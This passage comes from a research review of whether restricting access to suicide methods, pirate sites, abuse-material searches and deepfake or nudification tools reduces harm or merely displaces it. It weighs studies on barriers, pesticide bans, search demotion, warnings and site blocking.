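A fall in suicides by all methods is much harder to show. Too and colleagues found a ratio of 0.97 for all suicides, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.14, which they describe as no change. But the restricted method accounted for only about 5% of suicides in some of the places they studied. In those places, a 23% fall in suicides by that method would lower the total by about 1%, which is far too little to detect with an interval that wide.

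The answer can vary between cities. In Auckland, New Zealand, the authorities removed a bridge's safety barrier in 1996 and installed a new one in 2003, which let researchers study the effects of both changes. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* reports that suicides at the bridge rose from one a year with the old barrier to 3.2 a year without it, then fell to none after the new one was installed. The number of suicides by jumping in Auckland as a whole did not change. This would be consistent with people jumping elsewhere in the city when the bridge had a barrier, but a difference of two or three deaths a year could also easily go undetected in a city's total.

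A barrier on the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, Australia, seems to have reduced suicides by jumping across the whole state of Victoria. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* estimates that the state's rate of suicide by jumping was 65% below the expected rate after the barrier was finished, though the expected rate depends on how the researchers projected earlier trends. Jumping's share of all suicides fell by much less, from 4.6% to 3.6%.

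### The Golden Gate Bridge net

San Francisco finished installing safety nets along the Golden Gate Bridge in January 2024. Shin and colleagues counted 554 confirmed suicides in the 223 months before installation began, or 2.48 a month. The rate fell to 1.83 a month during installation. In 2024 eight people died, or 0.67 a month, which is 73% below the rate before installation. Four people died in 2025, none of them between June and December (Rodríguez, 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge deaths by suicide down 87%*).

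At the earlier average of 30 deaths a year, about 60 people would have died in those two years, but 12 did. Suicides at the bridge had already been declining since 2013, so 60 may be too high. At the rate during construction, 44 people would have died, which is still 32 more than the actual number.

The published study could not test whether suicides at other places or by other methods replaced any of those deaths. Shin and colleagues had the bridge authority's monthly reports, which cover neither, and only one year of data after the nets were complete. They note that a proper test needs a register of the place and method of every suicide in the city or state, like the one Victoria has.

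Staff and others also intervened less often to stop people from jumping. The Golden Gate Bridge Highway and Transportation District puts the number of interventions at up to 200 in a typical year before the net. There were 132 in 2024, and KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in* reports 94 in 2025. Fewer people may now be going to the bridge in a crisis, which could mean that fewer people are attempting suicide or that they are going somewhere else.

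People still disagree publicly about what happened to them. A man who survived a jump from the bridge told Rodríguez that people would find other ways and that the $224 million should have gone to mental health care. A psychologist from a suicide prevention charity replied that there isn't much evidence that people switch when they lose access to their preferred method. Each may be right about some people, but we can't tell from the bridge's own figures how many switched.

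### Poisons: fewer deaths, sometimes without fewer attempts

Restrictions on poisons cover whole countries, so they can change national suicide rates more than restricting access to one bridge can. The strongest results come from pesticide bans. Steeg and colleagues report that in the better studies in one high-quality review, suicides by pesticide fell by 28% to 61% and suicides by all methods fell by 7% to 45%.

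Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world when it finished banning the most toxic class of pesticides in 1995. Knipe and colleagues found that suicides by poisoning fell from 42 per 100,000 people in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. Suicides by hanging rose from 3 per 100,000 in the mid-1970s to 8 in 2010–12. Even if all the additional hangings were substitutes for poisoning, they would offset only about a sixth of the fall in poisoning deaths. The bans probably don't explain the whole fall, because rates among young people had begun to drop in the early 1980s.

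In Sri Lanka, hospital admissions for poisoning rose by 41% among men and 56% among women between 2004 and 2010. But deaths per 100 pesticide admissions fell by about half, from 9.7 to 4.6 among men and from 4.1 to 2.0 among women. Many of the people saved in those years seem to have poisoned themselves anyway, but with a less toxic substance. This kind of success depends on the remaining options being less harmful, which may not be true of AI tools. If a boy loses access to one nudification app and uses another that makes equally convincing images, the classmate he targets is no better off.

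South Korea also shows that a fall in total suicides after a ban isn't enough evidence that the ban caused it. Within two years of a pesticide ban in 2011–12, suicides by pesticide fell by 2.6 per 100,000 and suicides by all methods fell by 4.6, according to *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021). There was no sign of an overall shift to other methods, but the total fell by more than pesticide suicides did, so something besides the ban must have been lowering it.

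In Taiwan, the evidence on substitution depends on the period studied. Lin and Lu (2011), in *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan*, studied the years 1983 to 1993, when the government restricted pesticides and the farming population shrank. Suicides by solid and liquid poisons, mainly pesticides, fell by about 70% among men and 74% among women. Suicides by hanging also fell, and Lin and Lu found only slight signs of substitution, among men aged 25 to 44. After 1993, the overall suicide rate rose, and methods that had been rare in Taiwan became common. A rise that late is hard to attribute to the restrictions, particularly as unemployment grew in the same decade, but a study ending in 1993 would not have captured it.

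Limits on medicines are closer to friction, because people can still buy the product. In 1998 Britain restricted how much of a common painkiller shops could sell in one pack. Five of six studies found that hospital admissions for poisoning with the painkiller fell by 11% to 31% afterwards. Early evidence on deaths was mixed, but later studies found a fall. Lim and colleagues' comparison for England and Wales found that suicides with the painkiller were 40% lower five years after the change, while suicides by other methods were about the same as before. The small inconvenience seems to have saved lives there.

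### When other methods rose

Domestic gas is the hardest case for means restriction. From the 1950s onwards, many countries removed the carbon monoxide from household gas or switched to natural gas, which took a common suicide method out of nearly every home. Lim and colleagues could calculate the effect for 13 countries. Suicides by gas fell in all 13, but those by other methods rose in eight, by roughly 25% to 66%.

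Steeg and colleagues treat this as evidence of method substitution, but Lim and colleagues think the rises were coincidental. The rates that Lim and colleagues collected allow a simple check, because substitution can't add more deaths by other methods than the number of gas deaths that disappeared. The table gives changes in deaths per 100,000 people for the eight countries, with England and Wales combined.

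| Place and period | Suicides by gas | Suicides by other methods |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | −8.7 | +0.7 |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | −4.0 | +3.1 |
| West Germany, 1963 to 1976 | −2.2 | +4.5 |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | −1.4 | +3.4 |
| Australia, 1960 to 1970 | −0.8 | +2.5 |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | −0.6 | +5.9 |
| Japan, 1969 to 1982 | −0.5 | +3.4 |

In five of the seven rows, suicides by other methods rose by more than suicides by gas fell. In Belgium the rise was almost ten times as large as the fall. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched to another method, that would not explain most of the increase in those countries. Lim and colleagues point to the spread of cars and dangerous prescription drugs in the same years.

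In Scotland, by contrast, the rise was about three-quarters of the fall, so substitution could account for all of the rise. In England and Wales, on these figures, substitution could account for at most a small part of the gain. However, a reanalysis that Lin and Lu describe found that overdose deaths among women and younger men had partly offset the fall in gas deaths. The national total can hide a group in which many people switched methods.

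Lim and colleagues also tested for substitution across 29 restrictions on poisons of all kinds. They reasoned that if substitution were complete, each fall in the restricted method would come with an equal rise in the others, giving a slope of −1. They found a slope of −0.06, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and concluded that the two changes were unrelated. The test is weaker than it looks because the equation printed with their chart uses the change in other methods to predict the change in the restricted one. Other methods fluctuated much more, for many reasons, which pulls a slope fitted in that direction towards zero. Going by the spread of the two sets of changes, complete substitution might have produced a slope of only about −0.2, which is inside their interval.

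The medians are more informative. The median change after a restriction was a fall of 1.18 per 100,000 in suicides by the restricted poison and a fall of 0.09 in suicides by other methods. If most people had switched, suicides by other methods should usually have risen.

Rules that left many sources of a poison in place did less to reduce suicides than rules that removed nearly all of them. Catalytic converters made car exhaust much less toxic, but governments required them only in new cars. In Australia, suicides by car exhaust were 36% higher ten years after the rule than before it. By contrast, suicides by domestic gas there had fallen by more than half in the decade after the gas supply changed. England's and Germany's rules on steering locks showed a similar contrast. Likewise, outright bans on pesticides lowered deaths more reliably than rules that let licensed users keep buying them.

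Incomplete coverage may also explain why the results for firearms are modest. Steeg and colleagues report small effects from weak studies, most of them American, and suggest that restrictions have less effect where households own several guns. In a review of youth suicide, firearm suicides fell in five of six studies, but the overall suicide rate among young people did not. The reviewers thought this might be because few young people in those countries used guns. Lim and colleagues cite an American estimate that a 10% drop in gun ownership goes with a 4.2% drop in firearm suicides and a 2.5% drop in all suicides. Since guns account for a little over half of American suicides, this is roughly the overall drop one would expect if hardly anyone switched to another method. But these are correlations, and places with fewer guns differ in other ways too.

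### Hiding information instead of removing the method

Demoting a page about suicide in search results is a closer parallel to hiding an AI tool than installing a bridge barrier is, because it doesn't take away any means of suicide. There is much less evidence on the effects of demotion, however. Steeg and colleagues' reviews cover jumping sites, medicines, pesticides, gases, firearms and roads, but not restrictions on information.

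Some of the physical evidence suggests that it matters whether people know of alternatives. Too and colleagues suggest that people may not move to the next bridge because the first place has a personal meaning for them, or because they don't know that other places exist. In an earlier Australian study of well-known sites, more than 70% of those who died had lived over five kilometers away, so many had probably passed other places on the way. If people choose a site by its reputation, a barrier works partly because the alternatives have low discoverability. Lin and Lu offer a similar explanation for Taiwan, where medicines and gas were easy to get in the 1980s and carried no special stigma, but few people thought of them as suicide methods.

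The most direct evidence on deaths comes from a change in newspaper coverage. In 1987, after a series of dramatic reports about suicides on Vienna's subway, Austrian experts issued guidelines asking journalists to tone down their coverage. Subway suicides and attempts fell by about 80% between the first half of that year and the second, and stayed low for years. The numbers were small and had been unusually high beforehand, so some of the initial fall may be regression to the mean. The guidelines also changed how often people came across the idea without affecting whether they could look it up.

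Studies of search results usually measure what a searcher would find, not whether people turn to another method. In 2008 Lucy Biddle and colleagues entered 12 suicide-related searches into four search engines and classified the first ten results of each. About one result in ten led to a site that encouraged or facilitated suicide, and the three sites that appeared most often were all of this kind. The study did not measure self-harm or deaths, so it does not show whether a different ranking would have changed either.

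Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has since tried to restrict a single site. In April 2025 it opened an investigation into a pro-suicide forum under the Online Safety Act. By July the forum was blocking visitors with British internet addresses. In November the charity Samaritans told Ofcom that people in Britain could still reach a mirror site, a copy at a different web address.

The mirror made the block incomplete, but the block may still have helped. A regular member of the forum would probably hear about a new address, while someone searching for the first time in a crisis might not. Ofcom investigated access and did not measure deaths or self-harm. A comparison with a country that left the forum open could help test whether the block saves lives, but the recorded deaths linked to the forum may be too few for a precise result.

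### Conditions for low substitution

Substitution varied enough between these cases that no single rate carries over to other kinds of harm. What may carry over are the circumstances in which it stayed small, and researchers can test each of them on an AI tool:

- **The restriction covers most of the easy routes at about the same time.** Household gas met this condition and car exhaust did not. If it matters for AI tools, a smaller share of the lost use should reappear when several app stores and search engines act together than when one acts alone.
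- **Few people know of an alternative they would accept.** A survey before the restriction could ask users to name another tool. Switching should be rare where most of them can't, and it should rise when news coverage or a friend's recommendation makes a substitute better known.
- **The motive fades before people find another route.** In that case, people who meet an obstacle should mostly not come back days or weeks later. Whether users of nudification services resemble people in a short crisis in this respect is an open question.
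- **The remaining options do less harm each time someone uses them.** This was the case in Sri Lanka, where attempts continued but deaths fell. For an AI tool, researchers would have to compare the harm from each use of the substitute with the harm from each use of the original, as well as counting users.

Taiwan's experience shows that all four tests also require researchers to keep counting for years, because an alternative method that hardly anyone knows about when a restriction begins can become common later.

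## What happens when search engines demote or hide harmful results?

The studies of suicide-related searches recorded what a searcher would see but not what people did next. In other studies, researchers changed the order of search results and recorded what people clicked on and, in one case, what they obtained. These experiments mostly involved ordinary products and pirated films. For sexual abuse material and deepfakes, the evidence comes mainly from search volumes and web traffic, which makes it harder to tell whether people gave up or went elsewhere.

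### How much a click depends on position

Results near the top of the page get the most clicks, but this alone doesn't show that position matters, because search engines try to put the most relevant results there. One way to separate the two is the examination hypothesis, which assumes that people click on a result only if they look at it and then find it relevant:

P(click) = E(k) × R

Demoting a search result moves it to a position where E(k), the chance that a searcher looks at the result in position k, is lower. It does not change R, the chance that someone who has looked at the result clicks on it.

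*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked students' eye movements as they used Google, to test how far people rely on a result's position. Some students saw the normal results, some saw the first two swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order. The students strongly favoured higher links, even when the summaries there were less relevant. Those who got the worse rankings looked more carefully but still didn't do as well. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, a later eye-tracking study, revisited the experiment and reached the conclusion in its title.

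Putting results in random order gives a cleaner measurement. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes such an experiment on a website where customers look for professionals. Position had a large effect, which fell steeply over the first few places and then flattened out, with little difference between 11th and 19th. But the effect was much smaller than the company had estimated from non-randomized data. Predictions of the effect of demotion based on raw click rates are therefore probably too high.

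People also find good results in low positions. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) shuffled the recommendations that a library website showed its users. Higher positions still got more clicks, but a position got 29% more clicks on average when it held the most relevant item.

Demotion should therefore have the most effect when it moves a result from the top of the first page to the second page or beyond. Moving a result from 12th to 18th place may have almost no effect.

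Demotion should also affect people who search for a service by name much less than people who search by general description. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) found that the effect of position varies with the kind of information people want. Someone who types a general description of a tool has no particular site in mind and will probably try whatever comes first, while someone who types its name has a reason to keep scrolling and will recognize it when it appears.

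Suppose that 90% of people who search for a tool by description look at the first result and 10% look at the ninth. Among people who search by name, suppose 95% look at the first and 70% look at the ninth. Demoting the tool from first to ninth would then cut clicks by 89% in the first group and 26% in the second. These numbers are invented, but this kind of gap is why demotion mainly affects newcomers. Delisting would remove the tool from both kinds of search, though people who know a site's name can often guess its address.

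### What happened when pirate links moved down

Demoting or hiding a result can reduce clicks without changing what people ultimately do, since they can search again or go straight to another site. In *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* (2019), Sivan, Smith and Telang studied how people ultimately behaved. They built their own search engine, recruited Americans from a survey panel, and asked each participant to choose a film from a list of 50 and find it online. Everyone got a $20 prepaid card and could keep the film and any money left over.

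The researchers randomly assigned participants to see different search results. One group saw a major search engine's unchanged results. Another group saw results in which the first three links on each of ten pages led to legal copies, and legal links replaced every pirate link on the first page. A third group got the reverse, with pirate links promoted and legal ones removed from the first page. A second experiment, with college-age participants, added milder versions that changed only the top three links on the first page.

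The table shows how many participants got their film legally. There were 196 participants in the first experiment and 234 in the second.

| Search results | General public | College-age |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48 of 60 (80%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Legal links promoted, mild version | Not tested | 37 of 49 (76%) |
| Legal links promoted, full version | 67 of 71 (94%) | 44 of 48 (92%) |
| Pirate links promoted, mild version | Not tested | 21 of 44 (48%) |
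| Pirate links promoted, full version | 37 of 65 (57%) | 20 of 51 (39%) |

When legal links were fully promoted, the share who pirated their film fell from 20% to 6% among the general public and from 38% to 8% among the college-age group. The mild version also appeared to help, but in groups this small, the difference between 62% and 76% could easily be due to chance.

Sivan and colleagues tested the claim, made by critics of demotion, that people who want to pirate a film will do so even if they have to click through a few pages. They looked at participants whose first search suggested they wanted a pirated copy. Across the two experiments, 25 of 31 such people (81%) got the film legally when legal links were fully promoted, compared with 4 of 25 (16%) when the results were unchanged. Those shown the promoted links didn't switch immediately. In the first experiment, they made about four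 searches each, compared with two and a half for those shown unchanged results.

Prominent pirate links also drew in people who hadn't been looking for them. In the first experiment, all 31 people whose first search suggested they wanted a legal copy got one when the results were unchanged. When pirate links filled the top places, 9 of 33 such people ended up with a pirated copy. If harmful AI tools work the same way, ranking them high could bring in some new users as well as serve existing ones.

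The experiment also recorded some displacement that click counts would not show. After trying the custom search engine, participants could go to any site they had in mind, and the researchers asked everyone where they had got the film. But the experiment covered one film in one sitting, so it doesn't show whether people would have returned to their old habits a month later.

The researchers' program at Carnegie Mellon University received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, though they say the association had no oversight or editorial control. The $20 card may also have made people more willing to pay, but every group got one, and another experiment that paid participants only $1.50 had consistent results.

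The bigger problem with applying this result to AI tools is that the researchers replaced the pirate link with a legal copy of the same film, and a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate can't get a legal version. A search engine can show him a news article about deepfakes instead, but that might only be enough if he was merely curious. The effect on nudification services would probably be smaller than the effect on piracy.

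### Searches for child abuse material after 2013

Child sexual abuse material has no legal substitute either. In July 2013 the British prime minister called on Google and Microsoft to stop people finding it through their search engines, and that November the companies announced that they had removed known material from their indexes, filtered results and added warnings to some searches. *Google, Microsoft block child abuse search results* (Hui, 2013) reports that Google's executive chairman said the company had cleaned up the results for more than 100,000 search terms.

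Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, compiled 72 English search terms strongly associated with child abuse material and tracked their volume on Google from January 2011 to August 2014. Search volume for these terms fell by 67%, while searches for adult pornography stayed steady. He also checked whether the searches had moved to Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not made similar changes. Searches for abuse material there neither fell nor rose.

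The fall was large, but its cause is uncertain. It began in July 2013, four months before the companies' announcement. Steel says the companies deployed the controls in the middle of that year, which would fit the timing. But the prime minister's demand also made headlines around the world in July, and in June newspapers had begun publishing Edward Snowden's documents about American internet surveillance. People may have stopped searching because they were afraid of being caught, whether or not the results had changed. Steel cautions against tying the fall to a single event.

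Changes in searchers' vocabulary probably don't explain the fall. Their vocabulary may have changed, as about a fifth of the most popular terms were different from those in a list Steel made in 2009. But he compiled the new list from terms in use in 2014, so changes in slang would be more likely to make searches seem to rise over time.

Searches did not rise on Yandex, which is fairly good evidence against a mass move to other ordinary search engines. Yandex had far fewer English-speaking users than Google, so even a modest share of Google's lost searches should have been noticeable there. As with street crime, the lack of a rise at the nearest substitute suggests that many casual searchers gave up.

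The drop in Google searches for abuse material is weak evidence about the most determined people, who may have moved to file-sharing networks or to Tor, which hides its users' identities and hosts much of the dark web. Steel couldn't rule this out. A year after the changes, The Irish Times' *Child sexual abuse searches cut by Google changes* reported that most searching for abuse material already took place on the dark web. If so, even a very large drop on Google would have affected only a minority of searches.

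Demand for abuse material on Tor is certainly high now. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, studied Ahmia, a search engine for Tor sites, over 140 days in 2025. Of almost 20 million searches, more than 3 million contained terms that Ahmia bans because they are connected with abuse material. Some of those searches were probably for something else, since the banned terms include general sexual ones. The figures also don't show how many of these people had tried Google first.

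Ahmia has hidden abuse material for years by filtering out sites that contain it and returning no results for banned terms. Between 2017 and 2024, searches for this material on Ahmia fell by 58% while total searches doubled. But people who learned that Ahmia returned nothing could have switched to another Tor search engine, so, as with Google's fall, this may not mean that fewer people looked for the material.

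### Warnings at the moment of search

A search engine can also show a warning above the results, which adds a moment's friction and may make people afraid of being caught. Randomized trials have tested warnings more directly than anyone has tested demotion.

In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2021), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues set up a men's fitness website and placed an advert on it for a fake pornography site. The advert promised models who had just reached adulthood, as a legal stand-in for abuse material. Of the 419 people who clicked on the advert, some went straight to the fake site's landing page and others first saw one of several warnings. Without a warning, 73% tried to enter the site, compared with 50% of those whose warning mentioned police monitoring or the criminal law.

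*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial closer to the misuse of intimate images. The researchers used the same fitness website to advertise a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The warning stated that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. The trial included 528 people who clicked on the advert. Of those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the warning text and 38% of those who also saw an animation of a man being arrested.

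CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime prevention research, rates such warnings "Effective". The trials show that a short message can stop about a third of people at that moment. But both took place on the same fitness website, and neither could show whether the men who turned back found another site that evening. The participants had also come through an advert rather than a search, so many may have had only a passing interest.

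Warnings on real sites reach people who typed the search themselves. Pornhub began showing one in Britain in February 2021, and in March 2022 it added a chatbot called reThink, which offered to connect people with a confidential support service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports about 4.4 million warnings by August 2023. In the year with detailed records, almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one.

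Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the warnings began and no comparison group of searchers who saw no warning, so the 82% can't be read as a success rate. Some people would have searched for such a term only once anyway. A "session" was a browser's history on the site, which could run for months or end as soon as someone closed a private window, so one person could appear several times.

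Changes to the chatbot allow a slightly better comparison. The table shows the share of all British searches on Pornhub that triggered a warning in July of three successive years.

| Month | What searchers saw | Share of searches triggering a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning, with the chatbot switched off for most of the month | 0.088% |

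The share was lowest when the chatbot was running, as one would expect if it worked. But the warning's wording had also changed twice by July 2023, and the comparison uses only one month from each year, so the low share could easily have other causes. Few people took up the offer of help. About 2.8 million chatbot displays led to 490 recorded visits to the support service's website.

Scanlan and colleagues found that people who came to Pornhub looking for abuse material mostly stayed after the warning and watched legal videos, which is a benign form of displacement. However, the records cover only activity on the site, so they can't show who later looked for the illegal material elsewhere.

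*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study, and it examines Google's warning on such searches. Several of the researchers work at Google. From August 2024 to January 2025, the warning appeared on about 20 million searches a month, including some from people looking for news or information. Google rewrote it in several countries in February 2025. The old version mainly gave instructions for reporting abuse material, while the new one emphasized the consequences of looking for it and linked to confidential help. The study compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine of those countries with 372,000 in five European countries where Google showed no warning.

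In a difference-in-differences analysis, the new wording cut the share of sessions with a repeat search by an estimated 3.8 percentage points (interval 2.6 to 5.0). The new wording replaced an existing warning, so the effect of having a warning at all could be larger. A comparison restricted to Europe gave a drop of 5.6 points. A further check comparing speakers of different languages within the same countries was abandoned because the groups were already on different trends before the change.

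Umbach and colleagues had only about three weeks of data from before the change and followed each person for a single session. They point out that someone who gave up after reading the warning looks the same in Google's records as someone who closed the page and opened a Tor browser. They recommend that companies introduce future warnings through randomized trials.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues randomized part of their experiment on Ahmia, testing eight messages about the law, the harm to children, self-control or distress against a neutral one. All nine included a link to an anonymous self-help program. All eight led more people to click the link than the neutral message did, and the messages about harm to children did best. The overall click rate rose from 8.73% before the campaign to 15.67% during it. Some of the rise may be due to the new page layout, which put the program's link first.

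Only 0.73% of sessions in Umbach and colleagues' study included a click on a help link. This rate isn't directly comparable with Ahmia's, partly because Google still showed ordinary results under its warning, while Ahmia showed none. But the Ahmia result suggests that some people can be persuaded even after they have gone to the trouble of using Tor.

### Google's demotion of deepfakes

In May 2024, after months of lobbying by victims and their supporters, Google confirmed that it was ranking deepfake pornography lower in its search results. Deepfake porn sites still appeared in the results, and The Star's *Google moves deepfake porn sites lower in its search rankings* (2024) reports that some advocates called the change too little, too late.

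The best-known figures on the effect of demotion come from the analytics company Similarweb. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024), quoting Bloomberg, reports that US desktop search traffic to MrDeepFakes, then the most popular deepfake site, was 21% lower in the first ten days of May than its average over the previous six months. Search traffic to the second most popular site was 25% lower.

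These falls are consistent with demotion working, but they are weak evidence because ten days is a short period and there was no comparison group. Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, because the six-month average included January 2024, when fake images of Taylor Swift spread widely.

The figures also cover only visits that came from a search engine. Members of a forum with hundreds of thousands of users could type its address or follow a link from elsewhere. If search had supplied 40% of all visits, a 21% fall in search traffic would have cut the total by about 8%, and by less if some searchers started going to the site directly. The figures don't include visits to smaller deepfake sites, which might have gained from the demotion of the two leaders, or any count of images made or people victimized.

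The 21% and 25% also aren't comparable to Steel's 67%, because Steel counted attempted searches, whereas Similarweb estimated how many people arrived at a site. The 2013 changes also combined removal with warnings and the threat of prosecution, a threat that demotion alone doesn't carry.

Google explained its policy more fully that July. Higham (2024), in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, describes four main changes:

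- When someone gets a fake explicit image of themselves removed, Google also looks for duplicates to remove.
- It then tries to filter explicit results from similar searches about that person.
- When someone searches for explicit fakes of a named person, Google tries to show news articles and other non-explicit pages instead.
- It demotes whole sites that have had many pages removed for fake explicit images.

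Higham writes that the year's updates had reduced exposure to explicit image results by over 70% on searches that named a person and sought this content. This may well have helped the people named, since fewer strangers would come across the images. But the figure measures what Google displayed, so it doesn't show how many searchers went to another search engine or straight to a deepfake site. It also excludes searches without a person's name, and Google published no method or underlying counts that would let outsiders check it.

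In September 2024 Microsoft announced that Bing was using digital fingerprints from StopNCII, a service for victims of intimate image abuse, to keep matching pictures out of its image results. Google said a year later that it would start using the same fingerprints. This method can hide a picture that a victim knows about and has reported, but not a new one that hasn't been reported yet.

All these policies mainly reduce the harm from each existing image by making it harder to find. They do much less to stop people finding the tools that make new ones. Indicator's *Faked Up 12* points out that Google's 2024 changes left nudification sites mostly unaffected, because these sites don't usually host the images their users create. Victims therefore have few pages to report, and the sites avoid the demotion that Google applies to sites with many removals. Nudification sites were still getting millions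 of visits from search engines at the time. Google had also promised to ban adverts for such tools, but Indicator found 15 different ones within a week.

To demote the tools themselves, search engines would have to act on searches that describe a nudification app without naming a victim. The piracy experiment suggests that rank matters most for these searches, because many of the people making them have not yet chosen a site. Google already responds to searches for child abuse material according to what the searcher seems to want, so it has the technical means to do something similar here. It could also introduce the change in a random selection of regions first, then compare visits to the demoted tools and their likely substitutes in those regions with visits in the remaining regions.

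## What happens when sites are blocked, age-gated or shut down?

Demotion does little to stop people who already know a site's address. Blocks, age checks and takedowns affect those people too, at least until they find a way around the restriction or another site. Researchers have studied such measures in film piracy, pornography, paid cyberattacks, drug sales and online harassment. Some restrictions barely changed total use, while others reduced use even at sites that stayed open. Much of the difference seems to depend on how close a substitute people had and how many access routes closed at once.

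### One blocked site, then 19, then 53

In 2012, British courts ordered the country's main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site in the UK. The courts ordered blocks on 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The pirated films all stayed online, and people could still reach them through other sites.

Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, tracked the browsing of British internet users for seven months around each set of blocks. Because nearly everyone in Britain faced the blocks, the researchers had no unaffected group to study. They compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never done so, since a block should change heavy users' behavior the most.

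The table shows the simple before-and-after fall at the blocked sites, then the estimated effect on other sites. Torrent sites help users download files from one another, while file-hosting sites store the files themselves.

| Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | Fell 80–95% | Rose at torrent sites, no clear change at file hosts | No lasting change |
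| 19 (2013) | Fell 80–90% | Fell at file hosts, no sign of a fall at torrent sites | Rose about 8% |
| 53 (2014) | Fell 88% | Fell | Rose 7–12% |

The first block mostly sent people to other piracy sites, while the later two moved some of them to legal services. This difference appears only in the other columns, since all three blocks look equally successful in the second.

Danaher and colleagues think the later blocks worked by making piracy harder to find and learn. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but losing 19 may mean having to find an unfamiliar site, work out how to use it and risk downloading malware. In 2013 visits fell at unblocked file hosts but not at unblocked torrent sites, whereas fear caused by the blocks should have reduced visits to both. Several of the blocked sites were directories of links to files on those hosts, so losing the directories made the hosts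 less discoverable. This diffusion of benefits suggests that restricting the places where people learn about tools can reduce the use of unrestricted tools.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In *Website Blocking Revisited*, Smith described an earlier version of the 2014 analysis that estimated a 22% fall in total piracy among affected users. The 2020 article gives no overall figure, because heavy users' visits to other piracy sites were already declining before the block. The three blocks also differed in the legal alternatives available at the time, as well as in the number of sites. Netflix had launched in Britain only in January 2012, so people who gave up piracy in 2013 or 2014 had better legal options than people who lost The Pirate Bay. The researchers observed only the three months after each block, and they belonged to the same film-industry-funded program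 as those who ran the piracy search experiment.

Even the 2012 block may have reduced piracy somewhat. The group that had used The Pirate Bay most in the preceding three months made about 220 fewer visits a month to the site and only 22 more to other torrent sites. But one visit can lead to several downloads, and some of these heavy users would have visited less even without the block, through regression to the mean.

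### Closing a directory or the store behind it

Two shutdowns that Danaher and colleagues summarize suggest that closing a single site can also matter if many others depend on it. Kino.to was a popular German directory of links to pirated films. After it closed, piracy rose at other sites, new directories appeared and legal viewing did not increase. Megaupload stored an enormous number of files itself, so closing it broke links on many other sites at once. Digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5% afterwards.

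Many AI image sites resemble Kino.to, because a website can be just an interface to a model that runs somewhere else. Closing the website leaves the model available to the next one, whereas cutting off a server that many websites share could affect all of them. But such a server would be easier to replace than Megaupload was, because an operator with a copy of the image model can put it on a new server fairly easily, while replacing Megaupload meant uploading a vast library again.

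### When access became free

If demand for blocked sites were fixed, people should start using them once the block is removed. Chen and Yang tested this in China by giving randomly chosen university students free access to the uncensored internet, while a comparison group kept the usual censored access. The experiment took place in 2015–2017, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center.

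Over 18 months, free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information, according to the abstract of *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019). Temporary encouragement did, and the students kept looking for it afterwards. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to look.

This is strong evidence that demand can depend on exposure as well as cost, because access was assigned at random. It also suggests that the effects of a burst of promotion can outlast it, so an advertising ban imposed after a tool has become well known might do much less than one imposed earlier. However, political news is very different from fake nudes. A student may have little idea what a foreign newspaper offers, while a teenager who has heard of nudification apps knows what they produce. Curiosity could therefore make free access matter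 much more for the apps.

### Age checks in American states

Louisiana began requiring age checks on pornography sites in January 2023, and other states followed. Of the two largest sites, Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana and withdrew from nearly all the other states, while its main rival, based in the Czech Republic, carried on as before. Users could therefore find a free and very similar alternative with one search.

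Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data from January 2022 to October 2024. They estimated what would have happened in each state without its law by using a generalized form of synthetic control, based on states that had no such law in force. Over the three months after a law took effect, they found these changes relative to that estimate:

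- Searches for Pornhub fell by 51%.
- Searches for the rival site rose by 48.1%.
- Searches for VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be somewhere else, rose by 23.6%.
- Searches for "porn" rose by 4.3%.

The timing in Texas suggests that the restriction caused the fall. Litigation delayed the state's law, and searches for Pornhub dropped only after a court let the law proceed and the site withdrew. Lang and colleagues also got similar results across 3,200 estimates using different reasonable methods.

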